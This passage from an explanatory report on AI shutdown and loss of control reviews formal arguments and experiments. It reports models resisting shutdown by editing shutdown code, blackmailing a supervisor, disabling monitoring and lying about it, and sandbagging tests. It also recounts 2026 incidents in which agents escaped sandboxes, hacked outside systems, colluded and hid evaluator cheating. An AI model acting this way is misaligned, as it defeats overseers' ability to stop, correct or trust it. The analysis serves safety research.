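Thorstad thinks the assumption of equal likelihood is implausible for leading AI systems. A person who has learned not to steal a garden snake doesn't have to be taught separately not to steal an albino one, and large models also learn general ideas such as theft and danger. He is right that training narrows the possibilities much more than Krakovna and Kramár allow. But a machine can also learn the wrong general idea, as the CoinRun agents did. So it matters whether a machine's training included requests to shut down, and Thorstad accepts that adding plenty of them would be a reasonable precaution.

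### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for conditions under which a machine would leave its off switch alone because doing so served its own goal. In their game, a robot's goal is to do what is best for the person in charge, but it is unsure what that is. When considering an act, it can go ahead at once, bypassing the person; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or defer, which means announcing the act and waiting for the person to permit it or press the switch.

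Suppose the robot estimates that the act has a 90 per cent chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 10 per cent chance of being worth −5. Acting at once yields 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5 on average. A person who never makes mistakes would permit the act when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so deferring to her yields 0.9 × 10 = 9. The difference of 0.5 is the average harm she prevents. Now suppose she errs 10 per cent of the time, whether the act is good or bad. Deferring then yields 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 5 = 8.05, which is less than 8.5, so even a robot designed only to benefit her would bypass the switch.

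The next table repeats the calculation for robots with varying degrees of confidence that the act is good. The last column gives the rate of human error above which the robot does better by acting at once.

| Robot's belief that the act is good | Act at once | Defer to a perfect person | Defer to a person who errs 10% of the time | Highest error rate at which deferring still pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
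| 50% | 2.5 | 5 | 4.25 | 33% |
| 90% | 8.5 | 9 | 8.05 | 5.3% |
| 99% | 9.85 | 9.9 | 8.91 | 0.5% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 0% |

A robot that is unsure whether an act is good has a reason to defer to a person, because her decision gives it information. If she presses the off switch, the act is probably bad, and the robot does better by its own standard if it doesn't go ahead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the act could be either good or bad. A robot that is already certain learns nothing from her decision, so deferring can't improve its choice, and it will defer only if she is perfectly rational.

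Human error makes a person's decision to switch a robot off weaker evidence that it should stop. If she pressed the switch at random, her choice would give the robot no information, and it would have no reason to wait for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so it would be irresponsible to show her an off switch.

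A fixed error rate of 10 per cent is a simplification, because people in the original model make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. They permit an act worth *U* with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*U*/*β*)), where a larger *β* means more erratic judgement. By this formula, a person who wrongly blocks an act worth +10 one time in ten would wrongly permit an act worth −5 one time in four. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) replaced both this formula and the bell curve that the original used for the robot's beliefs, because such assumptions are "typically not realistic". It worked out what the robot would do for any belief and any pattern of human error.

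Designers cannot solve the problem by making a robot as unsure as possible about what people want, because a robot with no idea cannot tell which act to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that a robot with more doubt than the evidence justified was more willing to wait but less useful, and that the loss of usefulness grew with the number of acts it had to choose from. In the game, the person is also the robot's only source of information about her wishes. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what she wants and then decide for itself.

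The result also holds only for a robot that already aims to benefit the person. A machine that is certain that its goal is to make paperclips would learn nothing about paperclips from a person's decision to switch it off, so it would have the same reason to prevent her from doing so as to prevent a power cut.

### Thornley's shutdown theorem

In 2024, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a theorem that also covers machines with other goals. It concerns a machine that can leave its shutdown button alone or make a press more or less likely. According to the theorem, as Thorstad presents it, the machine will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will reliably try to bring one about if it prefers what it expects after a press. "Prefers" means only that the machine ranks one prospect above the other when it chooses.

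For example, suppose someone will press a machine's shutdown button with probability 0.5 if the machine does nothing, 0.1 if it blocks the button and 0.9 if it encourages a press. If the machine assigns a value of 10 to staying on and 0 to being shut down, its expected value is 5 for doing nothing, 9 for blocking the button and 1 for encouraging a press. If the two values are swapped, encouraging a press becomes the best choice. Designers would like the machine to leave the button alone, but that isn't its best choice in either case.

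Thornley makes six assumptions. Five of them describe an orderly chooser:

- Its ranking of two options does not change when other options become available.
- Its rankings are consistent, so that if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
- It favours a higher chance of a result that it prefers.
- It does not mind when probability shifts between results that it ranks equally.
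- It plans by predicting its own later choices and working backwards from them.

The sixth assumption is that the machine does not care whether it has tampered with the button, except for what happens as a result.

Thorstad does not dispute the proof, but he objects that nobody in Thornley's model asks the machine to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it finds on a walk but drops it when he tells it to. A request could change a machine's behaviour because it is evidence that carrying on would be dangerous, as in the off-switch game. A machine that cares about people's wishes would also see a difference between obeying and disobeying, so the sixth assumption would not hold for it.

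Thornley argues that it would be hard to train machines to dislike tampering with their shutdown buttons. Thorstad replies that designers would need to train this particular dislike only if the machine were already willing to cause a catastrophe and ignore a warning. They disagree mainly about how well training will work, which a theorem about choice cannot settle. Designers can still use Thornley's result to identify what they would have to change. They can make the machine care about tampering or remove its preference between staying on and shutting down.

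Thornley has pursued the second option with Carissa Cullen and other colleagues. They trained agents in simple grid games to have no preference between a longer and a shorter game, and to collect as many coins as they could in either. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly. Thorstad thinks this makes machines less useful. In his example, a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. An ordinary agent learns to press the button and collects both coins on the grid. A neutral agent chooses at random between the short and the long game, and would do so however many coins the long game offered. A hospital might accept this in a care robot, but the loss would be larger in a machine whose work took months.

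### Machines with several goals

Thorstad's wider objection to the coffee example is that it gives the robot only one goal. Suppose fetching the coffee is worth 10 to the robot, and it has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding if it stays on. Resisting shutdown then gains it an expected 9. If it also counts defying its owner as a loss of 12, it will let her switch it off. Staying on helps the robot fetch the coffee, but whether it serves the robot's goals overall depends on what they are and how much weight each has. Thorstad adds that an existential catastrophe would frustrate many possible goals. A machine that gave any real weight to human welfare, or to what people want, would have a strong reason not to cause one.

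The strength of the reason depends on how much weight the machine gives each of its aims. If the robot counted defiance as a loss of only 2, it would resist. A machine might care a little about people but value its other aims so highly that they outweighed the harm of disempowering humans. Thorstad accepts that this could happen, and calls it "rapid swamping", but he thinks nobody has shown that faults in training will go that far. To support his view, he gave the language model GPT-4o the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused on moral grounds, but a model may understand what an instruction leaves out and still not act on that understanding, and GPT-4o is now an old model. Experimenters have since found that some language models avoid shutdown in tests, though Thorstad doubts that the results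 carry over to catastrophes.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but does not think power is one of them. His formal work suggests that very capable machines may tend to keep their options open. However, Thorstad reports that Gallow argues disempowering humanity could close options, since it would leave the machine with fewer agents to deal with. Gallow also warns against proving the thesis by definition, since power is obviously useful if it means the ability to pursue your ends without giving anything up. Another philosopher, Nathaniel Sharadin, is sceptical of instrumental convergence arguments more generally.

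Tarsney wrote partly in reply to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's argument. He defines power independently of the machine's goals, so that one position gives more power than another if it lets the machine bring about everything the other does, with the same probabilities, and something else besides. He proves that a machine with unknown goals is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position, as long as it maximises expected value and the observer has no reason to think it favours one outcome over another. If the position extends what the machine can do in every direction, the machine is almost certain to choose it. Survival usually counts as more power, because a machine that is still running can choose to do nothing and get roughly what would have happened without it.

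Tarsney admits that these short proofs may look too simple to matter, but answers that they also show what a machine would give up for power. A machine will accept some risk of a bad outcome to reach a position that extends its abilities in every direction. A definition that counted power as useful because gaining it had no downside could not show this.

### When the argument predicts behaviour

Most real choices close some options while opening others, and in those cases Tarsney's ranking often doesn't determine which choice gives more power. For example, a machine might face four possible outcomes. In one position, it can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. A machine that only wants to avoid one disaster is certain to succeed in the first position but has a 5/6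 chance in the second. A machine that wants only one particular outcome has a 1/3 chance of getting it in the first position and a 1/2 chance in the second. Neither position is more powerful for every goal, so an observer who doesn't know the machine's goal can't predict which it will choose. Tarsney proves that no way of ranking every possible position by power can avoid this problem.

The argument that machines with different goals might all seek power is strongest when a machine has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. That ability would make almost any goal easier to reach, so a machine would have reason to decline it only if its prospects were already excellent or if the attempt would set back its goals too much. The argument is much weaker in a world where many people, companies and machines hold each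 other in check, because no one can expect to gain that much control and trying for it is dangerous.

An agent can also seek power without taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want the same toppings and would each give way to anyone who asked for something else. Each of them has complete power over the order. Conflict begins when agents want different things and will not give way, because each can then be sure of getting what it wants only if the others cannot stop it. A machine might also dislike seeking power in itself, but Tarsney argues that an observer who knows nothing about its goals should think it just as likely to be attracted to power.

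The argument is weakest where it treats a machine's goals as random, because designers choose the training and so know something about what goals to expect. It holds up better as a conditional claim. If a machine chooses plans for their results, can better achieve its goals by staying on, and gives little weight to what people ask of it, then it has a reason to resist shutdown, even if nobody gave it the goal of surviving. How far it would go depends on what it could gain and how likely it was to succeed. A coffee robot in a busy office has little to gain from resisting and would probably fail, while a machine that could expect to overpower everyone who might stop it would have much more reason to try.

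## How people could lose control of machines

A machine with a strong reason to resist shutdown may still be under control because it has no way to act on that reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as a situation where nobody controls at least one general-purpose AI system and people could regain control only at extreme cost, or not at all. If a care robot rolls away from a nurse who is reaching for its switch, but a porter can corner it a minute later, the situation does not meet this definition.

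Other bodies define loss of control more broadly. In September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the United Nations General Assembly, published a brief called *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. By its definition, people have lost control of an autonomous AI system once they can no longer count on being able to steer it, keep it within limits or switch it off. A robot that often got away from its nurse would meet that definition even if the porter could easily catch it. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, quotes a policy practitioner who called the term "poorly defined to date", and notes that it technically covers a chatbot getting round one of its own safety limits. People who agree on the facts of an incident can therefore disagree about whether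 it was a loss of control.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its plans for emergency response on whether regaining control would be "extremely costly" or "impossible". Suppose a program had copied itself onto computers in many countries. If governments could remove it by closing large data centres for a month, regaining control would be extremely costly, but they could plan for it. If copies always survived to spread again, the loss of control would be permanent. The paper adds that even a permanent loss would not necessarily mean extinction, since the outcomes could range from a dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity.

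### Three conditions for a machine to escape

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for people to lose control of a machine, it would need the ability to undermine their control, a tendency to use that ability harmfully, and a deployment that gives it the chance. Consider a software agent that a care home uses to plan shifts, order medicines and operate the door locks. It would have the ability if it could hide its actions from the manager. It would have the tendency if training had left it with a goal, such as keeping spending low, that it kept pursuing against the manager's instructions. Its opportunity would depend on how important the systems it touches are, how it can reach the outside world, and what it has permission to do, so it would have little opportunity if it could only suggest shifts.

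This kind of escape requires all three conditions, so removing any one of them prevents it. Multiplying their separate probabilities would misstate the risk if the conditions tend to occur together, and there is some reason to expect that they do. Suppose each condition held in a tenth of cases. All three would hold in one case in 1,000 if they were independent, but in one in ten if they always occurred together. The report cites early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to find and exploit mistakes in the feedback that trains them, which links ability to tendency. Commercial pressure can also lead companies to give capable systems more access and to spend less on safeguards.

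The report lists seven relevant abilities: carrying out plans without help, deceiving people, persuading them, working out what they believe, recognising one's own situation, evading monitoring, and copying oneself. Experts disagree about which combination would be enough for people to lose control. By February 2026 researchers had seen simple versions of several of these abilities in laboratories. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated monitoring system and gave false answers when questioned about it. Some models scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous abilities after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. The evidence on copying was weaker. In one study a model copied to new servers what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned). However, models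 could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers.

Situational awareness includes noticing that a task is a test. The report describes models regularly doing this, and gives examples from the reasoning text of OpenAI's o3 model. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, is more cautious. It finds emerging support for strategic deception and reward hacking but calls the evidence on situational awareness highly contested. This is one of the more important disagreements in the field, because good test results would be nearly worthless if a model behaved well only when it recognised a test.

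Someone might instruct a system to escape control out of malice, or because they had grown attached to it and thought its restrictions were wrong. The more common worry is that faulty training produces a harmful tendency by accident. In one experiment that the report describes, human feedback unintentionally trained AI systems to be better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers any more correct.

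### Handing over control without a struggle

Everything so far concerns active loss of control, in which a machine works against the people who try to correct it. People can also lose control passively, by relying on machines for more and more decisions until they no longer meaningfully supervise the machines. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025), which makes the best-known case for this possibility, argues that even incremental improvements in AI could eventually disempower humanity by weakening human influence over the systems that society depends on. This could happen without any machine seeking power or resisting shutdown.

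Suppose that a city has 20 people who can dispatch ambulances by hand and needs at least 8 of them to run the service without software. The city installs a program that does the job faster, and stops training new dispatchers. If a quarter of the remaining dispatchers leave each year, the city has 15 after one year, about 11 after two, 8 after three and 6 after four. During the fourth year, it becomes unable to switch the program off and keep the ambulances running, even though the program has not changed and no official decided to give up control.

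At this stage the city could still reverse the loss by training new dispatchers, though that would be expensive. Reversing it becomes harder as hospitals and neighbouring cities build their own software around the program, and as the people who remember how to work without it retire. The city also has little reason to act early, because paying dispatchers who have nothing to do looks wasteful every year the program works.

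People can depend on a machine without losing control of it. A modern city cannot switch off its electricity grid either, but engineers understand the grid and can change how it runs. People would have lost control of the dispatch program if no one could tell whether its decisions were good, or if no one had the authority and skill to change them. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of this worry that other researchers have called accumulative, in which small weaknesses build up over years until some trigger turns them into a crisis. In the ambulance example, the trigger might be a software fault in the sixth year, when too few dispatchers are left to take over.

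Something similar may be starting inside AI companies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a July 2026 report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, notes that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations. The people in charge may then struggle to understand and check this oversight. This would also make active loss of control easier, since there might be no human supervisor to catch a machine that evaded its automated ones.

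### How control fails in an ordinary system

Engineers have methods for finding out how people could lose control of dangerous equipment, and these apply even to machines that aren't trying to escape. Barrett and colleagues adapted one such method, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), to AI. STPA is based on a theory of accidents called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a person or a machine, sends commands to a process and receives feedback about it. The controller chooses commands based on its model of the process's current state. An accident happens when this loop fails to keep the process within safe limits.

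An analyst begins by naming the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then draws the control loop. The analyst next looks for unsafe commands, and for the circumstances in which someone might give one or fail to give a necessary command. For example, when a nurse supervises a robot lifting a patient out of bed, the loss to prevent is an injury, and the hazard is that the robot moves while the patient is not properly supported.

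The nurse's command may fail. She presses the stop button, but the robot treats it as a pause and starts again ten seconds later. The feedback may also fail. If a pressure sensor sticks, her screen may show a secure grip while the patient is slipping, so she has no reason to press the stop button, even though it would work. She may also misunderstand what the robot will do, even when the button and the screen both work. If a colleague switched it from manual to automatic mode while she was out of the room, she may expect it to wait for her and stand in its way.

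Even a supervisor who makes no mistake can act too late to stop a machine. A robot arm moving at half a metre per second travels a metre if its supervisor takes two seconds to react. If a software agent issues one command a second and its manager checks the log every hour, it can issue 3,600 commands before the manager sees any of them. In the Cruise accident, the remote staff connected too late to stop the taxi from dragging the woman.

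Barrett and colleagues point out that AI systems can create a hazard even when each one operates exactly as its developers trained it, because the fault can lie in how the parts interact. AI adds a further difficulty because the same system can be both a controller and a controlled process. The lifting robot controls the patient's movement, and the nurse controls the robot. If her screen shows the robot's own estimate of how secure its grip is, she will be misled by any error in that estimate. A separate camera would give her a chance to notice the error.

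Loss of control can be active or passive. In the active case, a machine may deceive its supervisor, which corrupts the feedback she receives, or disable its off switch, which blocks her commands. In the passive case, the commands and feedback may both work, but the supervisor has stopped looking at the screen or no longer understands what it shows.

Barrett and colleagues worked out their analysis for a simple loop with one controller and tried it on an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chat messages. They leave groups of interacting agents, systems that modify themselves and systems without a single controller to later work. The method therefore does not yet cover gradual disempowerment, which involves systems without a single controller, or the most serious incident of 2026, which involved a large group of agents. It also does not address how to give a machine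 the right goals.

### Experiments with shutdown

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, tested whether language models resist being shut down in the middle of a task. Thorstad calls this the most comprehensive assessment so far. The researchers gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems in an isolated computing environment, where a model had to run a command to request each new problem. Partway through, a message warned the model that its next request would shut the machine down. The researchers counted it as resistance if the model still went on to answer later questions, for example by altering the shutdown program.

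The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. Thorstad finds this unsurprising, because the researchers had told the models to complete a task and given them no reason to think that shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. An instruction in the user's message to allow shutdown cut resistance to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 per cent when the researchers made clear that this applied even if the task was unfinished, and to 2 per cent when they said that allowing shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

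Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the models were probably confused about what the researchers wanted. They added an explanation of how to comply to the stronger shutdown instructions, telling the models to keep requesting the next problem. Resistance disappeared in all three models they tested. It also disappeared when they told the models they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them, and that they would be wiped. A model with a strong drive to preserve itself should have resisted more after learning this, so the result is good evidence against such a drive in this setting.

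An independent replication supports part of each side's case. In a one-week project for BlueDot, which runs AI safety training, a participant repeated the experiment 100 times on o4-mini, another OpenAI model. The model resisted shutdown in about 15 per cent of runs, even though its standing instructions asked it to allow one. Palisade had reported 23.4 per cent for the same model and instructions. With wording modelled on the Google DeepMind reply, o4-mini never resisted in another 100 runs. That result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent, which would matter for a machine that received many shutdown requests.

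The coffee robot described earlier would also avoid shutdown because of its task, without any wish to survive. The reply by Rajamanoharan and Nanda therefore does not refute the instrumental argument, since a model that interferes with a shutdown to finish its maths problems behaves much as that argument predicts. It does show that people can often change how much weight a model gives to shutdown by telling it clearly what they want. That is reassuring as long as people remember to do so, but a nurse in an emergency will not have time to think about the wording of her order, so engineers cannot rely on careful wording instead of a switch that always works.

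Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* also tried the experiment on a physical machine. A language model controlled a robot dog, using images from its camera to direct it as it patrolled a room. Pressing a large red button in the room, labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN", would shut the robot down at its next action. When the model saw a person press the button, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown, for instance by changing parts of the robot's code. It did this in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. With only ten physical trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, so the two results do not conflict. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown made the behaviour less common, but did not eliminate it in simulation.

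The dog's designers had given the model access to the software that carried out the shutdown. A switch that cut the power directly and that the model could not access would not have had this weakness. The experiment therefore shows at least as much about where to put an off switch as about what language models tend to do.

In another test, Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails implying that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. The model put pressure on a person instead of interfering with software, so moving the off switch out of its reach would not have prevented the threat.

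Thorstad accepts that some future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations. He gives four reasons not to conclude from Schlatter and colleagues' results that machines would do so when the consequence was an existential catastrophe:

- Nothing in the experiment would have led to a catastrophe, or even to significant harm.
- It was a single study of a single task.
- Most of the resistance that remained after clearer instructions came from Grok 4, which researchers already considered unusually risky.
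- Further clarification removed the resistance in the models that Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested.

The strongest of these reasons is that the task involved no serious harm. A model that skips a shutdown to finish some maths problems may be treating the shutdown as unimportant, and it could behave very differently if carrying on would kill people. The objection that there is only one study is weaker now, because the robot dog and the blackmail test used other tasks, although the same organisation ran the dog experiment. The point about Grok 4 also needs qualifying, because o4-mini resisted in a substantial minority of runs despite an explicit instruction. Clarification worked completely on the maths problems but only partly on the simulated dog. The experiments make it reasonable to expect that a machine busy with a task will occasionally resist shutdown, but they are little help in predicting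 what a machine would do if the stakes were catastrophic.

### The incidents of 2026

Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got past the restrictions on their network access and broke into computer systems belonging to OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. No human directed the agents' individual steps. According to the UN panel's summary of its brief, the agents also communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it.

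dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in the period that investigators examined. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently and reported in August that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and a model that OpenAI had not yet released.

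The agents seem to have had a narrow aim. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* describes them as looking for the answers to their test. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the program that scored them worked, rather than to steal the answers. On either account, the attack was a way to do well in the evaluation, which makes it an extreme case of reward hacking, and gaining access to more computers was a means to that end. The dpa-AFX report adds that some agents chose to "sacrifice" themselves for the group. If that description is accurate, these agents did not put their own survival first, and their shared goal explains their behaviour better than a drive for self-preservation would.

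People eventually regained control. The attack took place on 11–13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the company found on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, and moved to contain them. For about a week after the attack, OpenAI did not know what the agents it was running had done. In the engineers' terms, its feedback had failed and its picture of the agents was wrong, but it still had the power to stop them.

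Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that three of its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, according to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate*, and Meta reported a similar case in early August. Press reports of Anthropic's disclosure attributed the breaches to badly configured evaluations, some of which dated back to April. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) note in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that the OpenAI and Anthropic agents all started in internal environments that were supposed to be secure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had therefore made the same kind of mistake within a few months.

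Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, reads these events as an early loss of control. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for the brief, he says that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it all came together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names nearly the same three conditions. The brief itself, as quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, distinguishes a misaligned goal from ordinary error. A system that fails because it lacks knowledge improves as it becomes more competent, but one that competently pursues the wrong goal can become more dangerous.

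The other reading is that the agents were carrying out an assigned test in a badly built environment. The companies had asked their models to break into computer systems and had deliberately turned off some of the safeguards that normally make them refuse. The models did what the test called for, but against real targets, because nobody had properly isolated the environment. The panel's own press release supports this reading, calling it the "default interpretation" that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The brief lists failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response.

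The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because a badly built setting is one of the three conditions for losing control and so cannot show that control was never lost. They disagree mainly about whether the agents had a harmful tendency of their own. The agents' instructions and the missing safeguards explain why they were willing to attack computers, but not why they cheated the evaluator and tried to conceal it. The cheating and concealment are the strongest evidence for Bengio's view, though they may have been a habit that earned high scores in training rather than a considered plan. The practical problem would still be much the same, because a company that trains agents in this way would have to expect them to hide things.

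Whether anyone lost control also depends on the definition. OpenAI did not reliably constrain its agents during the attack, so the incident fits the UN panel's definition, at least for a time. It falls well short of the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because the company regained control within days of identifying the source, at a cost it could bear.

### Whether the February 2026 judgement still holds

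The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February before any of these incidents, concluded that current systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. The Korea Times still cited this as the report's position in September. Other organizations have since published more pessimistic assessments, but the main ones do not reverse that conclusion.

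In July, the *Singapore Consensus* described behaviour that undermines control as an early warning of loss of control and a major practical obstacle to safety testing. The UN panel's preliminary report, published the same month, found "no scientific guarantees" (quoted by Rudaw) that AI agents will not violate instructions. In September, the panel's brief concluded that stopping the Hugging Face attack did not guarantee that people could keep more capable agents under control. It did not predict a severe loss of control or estimate how likely one was. The October review of the evidence rated the plausibility of such scenarios as weak, but attributed this to immature evaluation methods and warned against reading the rating as a finding that the risk is low.

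Some of the grounds for the February judgement have weakened since. One was that agents reliably failed at longer tasks, although the report noted that the length of task they could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR estimated that the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days. By May it estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, which is about the longest METR's tests can measure. The report also described the worrying behaviours as rudimentary, confined to certain laboratory settings, and usually unsuccessful or quickly detected. OpenAI's agents combined several of these behaviours over several weeks and succeeded against real systems. Another company disclosed the attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents.

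The conclusion itself is harder to overturn, because it concerns whether a machine could stay out of control while people were trying to stop it. OpenAI could end the runs that produced its agents because it had started them. A machine that kept working copies of itself on computers its developer did not own would be much harder to stop. In February, the evidence that models could do this was weaker than the evidence for deception, and the attack on Hugging Face did not test this ability.

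## Machines built for defence and pursuit

An autonomous weapon is meant to harm someone, so it can do great harm even while people fully control it. It can also cause unintended harm by attacking the wrong people or by setting off a larger fight than anyone wanted.

### From detecting a target to stopping

A gun turret that guards a border has to detect movement, classify what is moving, and decide whether to fire and when to stop. South Korea briefly placed turrets with an optional autonomous mode along its border with North Korea (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023, *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*).

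Each step can fail. Fog may hide an attacker from the sensors. The software may classify a farmer carrying a shovel as a soldier carrying a rifle. Even if it classifies a soldier correctly, firing may be wrong because he is surrendering or a family is standing behind him. The law of war protects people who surrender and forbids attacks that would cause civilians excessive harm relative to the military gain. A sharper camera would not solve the problem of judging how much harm is excessive. A justified shot can still miss and hit someone else. Finally, the turret may keep firing after a ceasefire because the order never reached it.

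If each of the five steps went right 98 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all five would go right only about 90 per cent of the time.

### When most of the people marked are not targets

Suppose a drone searches a town of 10,000 people for 10 armed fighters. Its software recognises a fighter 95 per cent of the time and wrongly marks 1 per cent of everyone else as fighters. On average, it will mark 9.5 fighters and 99.9 of the other 9,990 people. If the drone attacked everyone the software marked, it would hit more than ten bystanders for every fighter. The supplier could still truthfully advertise the software as 99 per cent accurate, since it classifies about 9,900 of the 10,000 people correctly.

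The result depends heavily on how common the targets are, as the next table shows for the same software.

| Fighters among 10,000 people | Fighters marked | Bystanders marked | Share of those marked who are fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 99.9 | 8.7% |
| 100 | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 90 | 91% |
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 50 | 99% |

If an army tested the software on a front line where half the people in view were fighters, the software would almost always be right about the people it marked. In the town, it would be wrong about most of them. Engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,000 for even half of the people marked there to be fighters.

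A second check helps if it fails for different reasons from the first. Suppose a person reviews everyone the software marks and, using separate information, confirms 95 per cent of the fighters and 1 per cent of the bystanders. About nine fighters and one bystander would remain marked. If she has learned to trust the software and rejects only half of its false alarms, about 50 bystanders would remain marked.

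### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and incoming missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the batteries had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in a month when coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, even a tiny chance of error on each flight made a fatal mistake likely.

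Early on 23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. It did so because of the Tornado's flight path and because the battery received no signal identifying the aircraft as friendly. The computer's criteria covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world, but the board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the threat from Iraq.

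The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and the army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. According to the board, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited, because its flight path was about to change. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the air traffic around them.

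The next day, an American F-16 pilot fired at a radar that was tracking him and hit a Patriot radar, though nobody was hurt. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system wrongly classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

The Defense Science Board's task force found that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly and that units shared too little information. It also criticised the Patriot's largely automatic operation, which suited a heavy missile attack but not skies with many friendly aircraft, and recommended giving operators more control. People made the decision to fire at the Tornado, but they had little to go on except the computer's classification, so their approval was hardly an independent check.

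### What a pursuing machine needs besides a target

A defensive battery stays in one place, which its crew can study, but a pursuing machine can make errors in places its operator has not studied. A loitering munition that flies at 100 kilometres per hour can be 50 kilometres away after half an hour, anywhere in an area of about 7,900 square kilometres. If its operator confines it to within 5 kilometres of the launch point, the area is a hundred times smaller. The operator can then check who lives there and estimate how many of the machine's target identifications are likely to be wrong.

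Designers also have to decide when a pursuing machine should give up. A guard robot that follows an intruder until it catches him may chase him into traffic. If it loses sight of him in a crowd, it may start following someone else in a similar coat, so it needs to abandon the chase once it has lost sight of him for a set time. A weapon needs a time limit as well, because the facts that justified the attack can change, for example if the soldiers in a lorry get out and civilians get in.

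The hardest choice is what the machine should do when it loses contact with its operator. If it goes home, an enemy can defeat it by jamming the radio link. If it circles and waits, it may run out of fuel over a town. If it carries on, neither jamming nor its own side can stop it, even after a ceasefire. Armies want autonomy largely because of jamming, so they have a strong incentive to let the machine carry on, even though this gives up human control.

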